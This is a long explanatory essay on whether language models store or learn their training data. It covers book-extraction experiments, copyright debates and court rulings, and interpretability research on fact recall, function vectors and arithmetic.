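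A passage counted as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because the model must give the right token an average probability of about 87% fifty times in a row. At that threshold, the whole continuation takes about 10 bits to encode, compared with 150 for ordinary prose at 3 bits per token.

The controls support this threshold. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the Llama 3.1 models finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. Even with long prompts, the most likely of some 62,000 continuations had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Another control was Phi 4, a model trained without whole copyrighted books. In a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could complete only passages that are widely available elsewhere, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech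 by Barack Obama.

The results differed greatly between books and between models. The table gives the share of each of two books that lies within an extracted passage, at three levels of probability. All three models' training data included Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
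| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

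Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

These tests give the model real text from the book at every step, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract a whole book from one short prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few tokens of the first *Harry Potter* book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and kept feeding its own output back to it. The program used beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel and has no random element. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter number, but it gave no other help. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. The prompt and chapter numbers supplied almost none of the text, so the rest must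 have come from the model's weights.

Lemley and Cooper describe the same attempt with *Sandman Slim*. Given the opening sentences, the model wrote a hard-boiled monologue about hell, angels and Los Angeles that didn't follow the book's text. But its narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known as Sandman Slim, though neither name was in the prompt. The model had evidently learned something about the book, either from the book itself or from reviews and summaries, even though the book's wording wasn't extractable.

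A failed extraction does not prove that a text is absent from the weights. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. Lemley and Cooper stress that a model has either encoded a text or not, regardless of what today's methods can recover.

Some of the same researchers have since extracted long passages from commercial chatbots too, and in some cases nearly whole books.

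### Why some books and not others

The best-established cause of memorisation is repetition in the training data. In one small example, the seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, which came from several companies, had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*. Both regions contain famous quotations that appear all over the web. Some of these models may never have been trained on the rest of the novel.

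Training helps to explain this, because storing a passage that occurs a thousand times lowers the total error about a thousand times as much as storing one that occurs once, yet needs no more room. When capacity is limited, gradient descent can therefore reduce error much more by storing repeated text. The FineWeb experiments fit this account. Morris and colleagues had removed the duplicates, and the extraction rate for training passages eventually fell to the rate for unseen text.

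People quote and copy popular books more than obscure ones, which would account for much of the gap between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. The Books3 file of *Harry Potter* has British spelling, with "Mum" for "Mom", but the model produced American spelling. It may have learned the text largely from other copies, though it could also have Americanised the spelling while generating the text.

How much of a text a model memorises depends on more than repetition. For *The Alchemist*, the researchers could extract about 49% of the text from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size. Larger models generally memorise more, and newer Llama models memorise more than older ones. Developers' training choices clearly matter, but nobody can yet predict which texts a model will retain.

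### From stored books to "models copy"

In The Atlantic, Reisner uses such findings to attack what AI companies have said about their products. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. These statements are false as general claims, because a model from which someone can recover a whole novel holds a copy of that novel in any ordinary sense of the word, even though the copy is not laid out like a file.

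Reisner then goes further, from the stored books to his conclusion that models copy and do not learn. There are three claims here, and the extraction results support only the first:

1. Models have stored some texts.
2. Models store their training texts in general.
3. Storing and accessing texts is what models do, so they do not learn.

The capacity estimate and the results for individual books count against the second claim. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim* more than *Harry Potter*, at least with short prompts. Longer prompts would extract more text, but no method could recover text that never fitted into the weights.

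The third claim would need evidence about what a model does with text it hasn't stored. Reisner relies here on his picture of a model as a database of contexts. Taken literally, it runs into a problem of scale. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible contexts of just three tokens. Allowing a single bit for each would take about 4,000 times the estimated capacity of Llama 3.1 70B. A smaller database could hold only contexts that had occurred in training, but then it would have no entry for an email that someone wrote this morning. To continue the email, a model has to apply information from other texts to a new case, which is what generalisation means. (Chollet's database, which holds functions as well as facts, avoids this objection.)

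Reisner also cites a study in which 8–15% of the text that models generated appeared word for word on the web. Some of those matches may be copies and others stock phrases, but most of the generated text had no exact match.

A model can both copy and learn. A child who can recite a poem may also be able to read an unfamiliar one, but we learn little about the child's reading from the recitation. Morris and colleagues found both copying and learning in the same networks, in proportions that depended on the amount of data. Huang and colleagues measured how well models compress text written after their training, an ability that is also hard to explain by storage alone.

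Reisner's argument still holds as a warning about evidence. A model that produces a good essay on *1984* may be repeating someone else's, so a good answer on a much-discussed subject is weak evidence of anything beyond memory. He is also right that "learning" can suggest a closer likeness to people than anyone has shown. But a process can differ greatly from human learning and still produce more than copies. He adds that an image model has no conscious experience on which to base aesthetic judgements, though this has no bearing on how much of its training data the model stored.

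### Is "compression" the right word?

The law professor Matthew Sag replies to Reisner in *The Fallacy of Compression*. He accepts that training a model is compression as computer scientists use the term, but thinks the word misleads everyone else. People treat an MP3 as the song itself, because the missing information makes no difference to them. Calling a model compressed therefore suggests that it contains all its training texts in nearly their original form. Sag would regard "abstraction" or "learning" as equally valid names for the process.

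He adds that an ordinary lossy format discards the same kinds of detail from every file, by rules chosen in advance, whereas memorisation in language models is uneven and hard to predict. Proof that a model has memorised one work therefore doesn't show that it has memorised others to the same degree. In his view, people who use the word "compression" in court are avoiding a question that only measurement can answer. He quotes a lawyer in *Bartz v. Anthropic* who explained lossy compression by saying that a ZIP file loses some of the contents. ZIP is a lossless format, and the mistake lends some support to Sag's point about how lay people understand the term.

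Lemley and Cooper agree that a model isn't like a ZIP file or an MP3, and that memorisation varies from work to work. Their complaint is that Sag's criticism addresses only the everyday analogy. The technical claim is that the weights hold information about the training data, in bits, and that for memorised texts they hold enough to recover the wording. This explains why some works come out of a model and others don't. They point out that lawyers have the same difficulty with "fair use" and even "copy", which mean something different in court from what they mean in conversation, and that lawyers deal with it by explaining the terms rather than giving them up. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, so he isn't arguing the authors' side here.)

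Lemley and Cooper also answer a more radical objection from Adi Haviv and colleagues, who doubt that extraction shows anything about what is in the weights. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may carry information about the picture, but a separate system, with its own knowledge of what pictures look like, produces the recognisable image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the text itself. The prompt might still supply the content, and controls such as those with newly published books are meant to rule that out.

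Sag and his critics disagree more about vocabulary than about models. Both sides hold that how much a model has memorised has to be measured separately for each work. The term "compression" is useful when it is accompanied by a number, such as the 140 bits in the example above. It can then describe both a novel that a model has kept whole and one that it has mostly discarded. Sag is right that, without a number, the term gives a court almost no information about a particular book.

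### The courts in Munich and London

Courts disagree on whether model weights can count as a copy. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, has won two cases in Munich. In the first, decided on 11 November 2025, the court found that two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs in reproducible form. It ruled that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under German law, separate from the lyrics that appeared in answers. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights. The judges relied on the fact that very simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, and they named repeated content in the training data as a possible cause.

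The second case concerned Suno, a company whose model generates music, and six well-known pieces, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, a title and a style, but no melody or harmony, and the outputs still contained recognisable parts of the originals. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, reports that Suno said its weights hold only mathematically learned patterns, a defence familiar from the wider debate. The court rejected this defence on 31 July 2026 because the matches were too long and complex to be chance. GEMA had entered identical prompts up to 176 times for a single work, and Morrison Foerster expects the appeal to focus on this.

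Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), she wrote that although training on copyrighted works alters the weights, the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this. The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they appear to, because Getty never claimed that the model stored copies, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. Getty argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" without containing one, so the judge did not have to decide between rival experiments on memorised pictures. Her statement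 is therefore weak evidence against memorisation in Stable Diffusion, and even weaker evidence against it in language models. Reisner describes a researcher who got Stable Diffusion to produce near-exact versions of several dozen training images.

None of these rulings is the last word:

- **GEMA v OpenAI** is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.
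- **GEMA v Suno** is not final either. A case before the EU's highest court, C-250/25, may clarify how European law treats memorisation.
- **Getty v Stability AI** was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. A central issue is whether an "infringing copy" has to contain an actual copy.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, objects that the court in the OpenAI case inferred a stored copy from short fragments, such as a chorus of 25 words. It cites the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, but that estimate doesn't help OpenAI much. The chorus is perhaps 33 tokens. At 3 bits per token it needs about 100 bits, the estimated capacity of only 28 weights, although in practice the information would be spread over many more. A chance match would also be extremely unlikely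 if the prompt didn't supply the words. The objection is stronger against any inference from a chorus to a whole song, or from nine songs to everything else in the training data.

When a court finds that a model contains a song, it decides a question of fact between two parties, on the evidence they brought. The finding is good evidence against the general claim that models learn only abstract patterns. But the Munich court's test is whether a work is fixed in a form that someone can make perceptible, and many different mechanisms could meet that test. The ruling doesn't establish how the weights encode the lyrics, or how the same model handles a question that no stored text answers.

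The legal tests also differ in ways unrelated to the contents of the weights. US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect them to treat a model as a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, a better extraction method could make a model a copy of *Beloved* without any change to its weights.

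## Retrieval and stored functions: is answering a kind of lookup?

People who say that a language model "just looks things up" can mean at least five different things. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done so by:

- finding that exact prompt in a stored table, with "Austin" as the reply
- blending the continuations of similar texts in its training data
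- searching the web and copying the answer
- recalling from its weights that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin
- selecting a stored procedure, such as one for getting from a state to its capital, and applying it to this case

The answer is the same under all five accounts, so we can't tell from it which of these happened. But the accounts lead to different predictions about unfamiliar prompts, and about what happens when researchers change the network's activity partway through a run.

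### A table of prompts and replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that answers entirely by looking up stored conversations. Programmers write out every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

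This machine would pass a Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer has already thought of any clever pun it makes. He concludes that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

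Daniel Dennett suggested getting round this by requiring sensible responses without an exponential explosion in the amount of search. Block answers that this requirement is a condition on the machine's internal processing, which was his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, reveals its lack of intelligence.

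For a language model, the table would be far larger than the database of three-token contexts that was already too big for the weights. With the same vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts is

$$(10^5)^{100}=10^{500}$$

Most possible 100-token prompts are gibberish, but if ordinary prose takes 3 bits per token, there are still roughly $2^{300}\approx10^{90}$ plausible ones. That is far more than the number of tokens in the training text of Llama 3.1 405B, about $10^{13}$, or even the number of atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$.

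Block considers a similar count for an hour's conversation. With 100 sentences and $10^{15}$ meaningful choices for each, it comes to $10^{1500}$. A smaller version of his machine stores one reply to each possible remark, so only the choices for the judge's 50 sentences multiply, but that still leaves $10^{750}$ branches. His argument still holds, because it requires only that the machine be logically possible, but these numbers rule out the claim that ChatGPT actually is such a machine.

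It is harder to dismiss Block's weaker suggestion that a modest store of conversations plus a "bag of tricks" might imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person. He has in mind tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 200-line program that looked for key words and responded to any mention of a father by asking for more about him. The modern equivalent is the view that language models rely on counts of word sequences and shallow heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject this as a general account but accept that models use such methods alongside more sophisticated ones. On their view, we should therefore ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task.

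### Interpolation between examples

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, the economist Brad DeLong calls language models "kernel-smoother functions". He puts the chance that anyone has written a particular 20-word string before at less than 0.1%, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate. So for most prompts a model has no stored continuation to return and must interpolate between the texts it was trained on. DeLong thinks words like "reasoning" and "planning" make this harder to see.

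A kernel smoother is a standard statistical method for predicting an answer from similar cases:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

Here $x$ is the new case, the $x_i$ are stored examples, the $y_i$ are their known answers, and $K$ measures how similar two cases are. Suppose two houses resemble one that is about to go on sale. The closer match, with a weight of 3, sold for £200,000, and the other, with a weight of 1, sold for £300,000. The smoother predicts £225,000. For text, the stored answers are next tokens, so the weighted average gives a probability for each possible next token.

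How well a smoother predicts depends on how $K$ measures similarity. If $K$ counted shared words, the Dallas prompt would be very close to the same sentence about Oakland, which has a different answer, and far from a French question about the seat of government in Texas, which has the same answer. A smoother using this measure would do badly. A language model learns its own measure, which can place texts close together even when they have no words in common. Anthropic found that the proportion of features Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes.

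But the claim that models interpolate rules out very little when the measure is this flexible. Even a pocket calculator would count as a kernel smoother if $K$ gave all the weight to stored examples with the correct sum. DeLong's description fits both a model that matches surface wording and one that works out the answer in steps. He locates what he calls the "Deep Magic" of these models in the interpolation process and the shape of the training data, so he isn't calling the process trivial. But finding out which prompts count as similar, and why, requires looking inside the network.

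(Attention heads do compute weighted averages of this kind, with weights that depend on a learned similarity. What they average is vectors from the current context, though, and not stored training texts.)

### Search tools

DeLong illustrates his view with a request to ChatGPT for the archive.org address of the 2008 Oxford edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Interpolation doesn't help much here, because a blend of similar addresses would look right but wouldn't work. A model needs either a stored copy of the address or a search tool.

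When a product uses a search tool, it literally looks up information, though the model still has to detect that a search is needed. The query log will show whether a search took place, and switching the tool off will show how well the model does without it.

### Recalling a fact from the weights

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The interpretability researcher Mor Geva and colleagues have described the feed-forward part as a memory made of keys and values:

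$$\text{output}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the token's current vector. Each neuron $i$ compares $x$ with its key, $k_i$, and if they match well, it adds a large share of its value, $v_i$, to the output. The function $f$ keeps the contribution of poor matches close to zero. The keys and values are made of weights.

According to a later account by Geva and colleagues, a language model completes "The capital of France is" roughly as follows. Feed-forward neurons in the early and middle layers add associated information to the vector for "France", such as the country's language, continent and capital. Meanwhile, the vector for the last token, "is", picks up the information that the missing word is the name of a capital. Attention heads in later layers then carry the matching information from "France" to "is", where the model makes its prediction.

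This is retrieval in a reasonable sense, with the weights as the store, but it differs from a database query. Many neurons contribute to one fact, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical neuron also has several seemingly unrelated functions, so no single record holds the fact. A database query can also return no match, whereas this sum always produces some vector, so a model has to learn separately when to decline.

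### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question in two steps or has memorised a similar sentence. Because individual neurons are hard to interpret, they first trained a replacement model, which approximates the feed-forward parts of Claude using 30 million features. They then traced which features affected which others on this prompt and grouped features with related meanings.

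In the resulting graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" separately activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these two routes promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it with interventions on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the name-a-capital group largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital group, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital.

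In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A stored reply to the Dallas sentence wouldn't change in this way. The answer depended on an intermediate result that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the network could use a different intermediate result in the same way. The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, but for a few of these the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

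Both steps are still recall, but the network uses the result of one as the key for the other. A database can do the same with an operation called a join. A programmer has to specify the join, whereas training produced the network's connection between the two steps.

Claude used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. The published cases are the successful ones. The researchers present them as proof that such mechanisms exist, but those cases are weak evidence of how common the mechanisms are.

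Other research suggests that models chain facts unreliably. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises several studies in which models could recall both facts but failed the question that combined them. Sometimes a model found the middle item, but its later layers did not use it. A likely reason is that each run passes through the layers only once. If the network works out "Texas" after the layers that could have supplied its capital, the result comes too late. Writing "Texas" as a token avoids the problem, because the next run starts from the first layer with "Texas" already in the context.

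Models sometimes answer a two-step question correctly without taking the middle step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studied questions such as the birth year of a book's author. If $x$ is the book, $f$ maps it to its author and $g$ maps the author to the year. The models sometimes computed $f(x)$ on the way to the answer and sometimes went directly from $x$ to $g(f(x))$. They tended to take the direct route when the geometry of their vectors already allowed a simple translation from $x$ to the answer.

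### Selecting a stored procedure

Facts are only part of what Chollet thinks a model stores. When a user queries his database of vector programs for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the program key, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are inputs. Because the database is continuous, a request to "lyrically rephrase" the poem leads to a slightly different program nearby. Chollet regards prompt engineering as a search for the program that works best, and he argues that nobody would need to search if models actually understood the request. (This argument is weaker than it looks, because people also respond differently to different wordings of the same request.)

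Chollet offered this as a mental model, without experiments. The closest direct support comes from two studies of in-context learning, both from October 2023.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model first works out a rule from examples and then applies it. They used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They ran the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the vector for the final arrow from a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. If the model still answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from the saved vector.

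Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10–20% without the saved vector. The vector could also override the examples. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list but the inserted vector came from a task of picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The tokens closest to the vector for French-to-English translation included "English", a word that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

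Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with examples of a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any rule, and restored one head's average output at a time. The effect of head $h$ is

$$p(\text{correct}\mid\text{shuffled},\ h\text{ restored})-p(\text{correct}\mid\text{shuffled})$$

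In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the researchers picked the 10 heads with the largest average effect, out of 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the task's function vector. Adding it to the activity about a third of the way through the network had large effects. The figures below are average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, counting only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

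| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the examples. With the French vector, GPT-J continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". With the antonym vector, GPT-J produced the opposite of a word in 68% of sentences that began "When I think of the word", compared with 0.3% without it.

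A function vector $v$ seems to select a procedure without executing it. Adding it in the late layers did little, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the procedure. Addition alone also couldn't produce antonyms. If adding $v$ to "hot" gave "cold" and adding it again gave "hot", then $2v$ would have to be zero.

This matches Chollet's program key well, up to a point. The network can separate a task from its input, and the same key works on many inputs. But many of these tasks are largely fact recall, so the "procedure" for capital cities may do little more than specify which fact to recall. Taking the last item of a list is closer to a small program. Neither study explains how the network carries out the task, and we can learn little from tasks with short answers about a program for writing like Shakespeare.

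Later studies have found the same kind of vector, but their results complicate the idea of lookup. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted effective vectors from newer models and found that they were active mainly at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used a different method to pick heads in GPT-J. On one task, only two of the ten heads it picked matched those chosen by the earlier method, yet the resulting vectors worked at least as well, so the lookup key may not have a single location. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that inserting a vector recovers only part of the examples' effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a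 task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, it would be more like a blended example than the address of a program.

### What recombination adds to lookup

Lookup can return only what is stored. A system that can also combine stored functions can handle far more tasks than it has entries. Twenty ways of choosing an item from a list and 20 ways of transforming it take up 40 entries but cover 400 tasks. A set of 20 functions can form about 10 trillion different ten-step chains.

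Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors combine like this. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to give the first country's capital, and another is to copy the last item. They combined the vectors for these tasks to make one for a new task, giving the last country's capital:

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

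They did the same for other tasks on the last item of a list. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy when given ten examples in the prompt, a function vector taken from such examples, or the combined vector.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
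| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

So choosing an item and transforming it are separate enough in GPT-J that some tasks can be combined by addition, although this doesn't work well for others. In this experiment, however, the researchers combined the tasks, not the model.

Chollet long thought that language models couldn't recombine stored programs into a new program by themselves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he summed up their method as "memorize, fetch, apply". He argued that with suitable training data it could reach any level of skill at any task, but that it couldn't adapt to a new task, because that requires a new program. His evidence was ARC-AGI, a benchmark he designed. Each puzzle has a different rule, which the solver has to infer from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply to another grid.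 GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%.

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Chollet concluded that o3 had fixed the inability to recombine knowledge. He thought it did this by searching through possible chains of thought, each serving as a new program written in ordinary language, though he acknowledged that he was speculating. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, so it was familiar with the format, but the test puzzles were not public. In a remark Willison quoted in January 2025, Chollet said that a system that passes the test has something that "isn't pure memorized skill".

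Chollet still describes a store of knowledge and functions, but he no longer thinks models can only retrieve from it. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit reasoning systems with genuine progress on new problems but argue that the systems' reasoning remains tied to what they know. They say the systems of 2025 could reliably automate a task if the pretraining data covered it well enough and a program could check the results. They think human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in the same way.

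The same publication describes CompressARC, a network that solves such puzzles with almost no stored information to retrieve. It has only 76,000 weights, which start at random values. It trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, looking for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solves 20% of the puzzles in the original benchmark's evaluation set. CompressARC isn't a language model, and its designers built some helpful assumptions into its structure, but it shows that a network can find a rule by compression without any earlier examples to draw on.

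### Which training texts an answer depends on

Researchers can also test the lookup account by asking which training documents an answer depends on. If a model retrieves its answers, each should depend heavily on a few documents that contain it. If it has learned a general method, many answers should each depend slightly on the same documents, including ones that demonstrate the method on other numbers.

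*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required simple mathematics. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

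The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. The researchers estimated the effect instead:

$$\text{influence}(d)\approx-\nabla_\theta\log p(\text{answer})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(d)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L(d)$ for the training error on document $d$. The matrix $H$ describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights change. The expression $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(d)$ estimates how the weights would shift if $d$ counted for slightly more in training, and the remaining factor converts this shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer. For every question, Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents this way, about 2.5 billion tokens. They divided each score by the information content of the answer to compare long answers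 with short ones.

For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions. The researchers found the answers to only two of the smaller model's mathematical questions and none of the larger model's. Individual documents also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer.

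The documents that influenced answers to mathematical questions often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that showed how to calculate a slope, such as a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

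These results fit a learned method better than stored answers, but several things limit them:

- **Sampling.** The 5 million documents are a small part of the training data, and highly influential ones may be missing. Ruis and colleagues checked whether the sample contained answers that simply hadn't ranked highly. It did for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, at least for single steps. For slopes and equations they found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top 500 means less there.
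- **Repetition.** A model may have seen "7 − 4 = 3" thousands of times. Any one copy would then have little influence, even if the model had memorised the result.
- **Approximation.** The estimates cover only the feed-forward weights, hold attention fixed and ignore instruction tuning. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, removing the documents that scored as influential did reduce accuracy more than removing random ones.
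- **Range.** The researchers chose simple tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They don't claim that models never retrieve answers to reasoning problems.

In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical answers than for factual ones. The opposite would be expected if the mathematical answers relied on a broader range of documents. Ruis and colleagues think the result could be noise, or that a model may need to be trained on a fact many times to memorise it.

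Two later studies change the training data instead of estimating influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models briefly on such data before ordinary training on language, code or mathematics, and found that they then learned better from the ordinary data. The abstract sequences contain no facts about the world, so the benefit can't come from stored answers to later questions. These experiments show that training can leave a model with something reusable that is neither a fact nor a copy of a text, though they don't show which documents a commercial model used for a given answer.

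## Rules and rules of thumb: how models do arithmetic

The study of influential documents suggests that models answer simple mathematical questions with a learned method, but doesn't identify it. Addition is a good place to look for such a method because anyone can list every case and check every answer.

There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A model could store all the answers, but stored answers don't help with a sum that was missing from the training data. It could use heuristics, rules of thumb that work on some range of sums and fail outside it. These get many unseen sums right but fail in patches. Or it could apply a general rule, which works throughout the range it covers. The schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, for example, works for numbers of any length.

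### Grokking

The clearest case of a network switching from memorising answers to computing them was discovered by accident. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The network had memorised its training examples and seemed to have stopped learning, but it could later solve examples it had never seen. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 and called it grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for deep understanding.

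In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. Its task was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113 (addition modulo 113), so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, making 40,000 passes through this set. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Memorizing the training sums can't explain this, because even if the network treated 5 + 8 and 8 + 5 as the same sum, the training set would have covered only about half of all the sums.

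### Numbers as angles

The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Going past the top of the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. The computation has three steps:

1. The network turns each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle.
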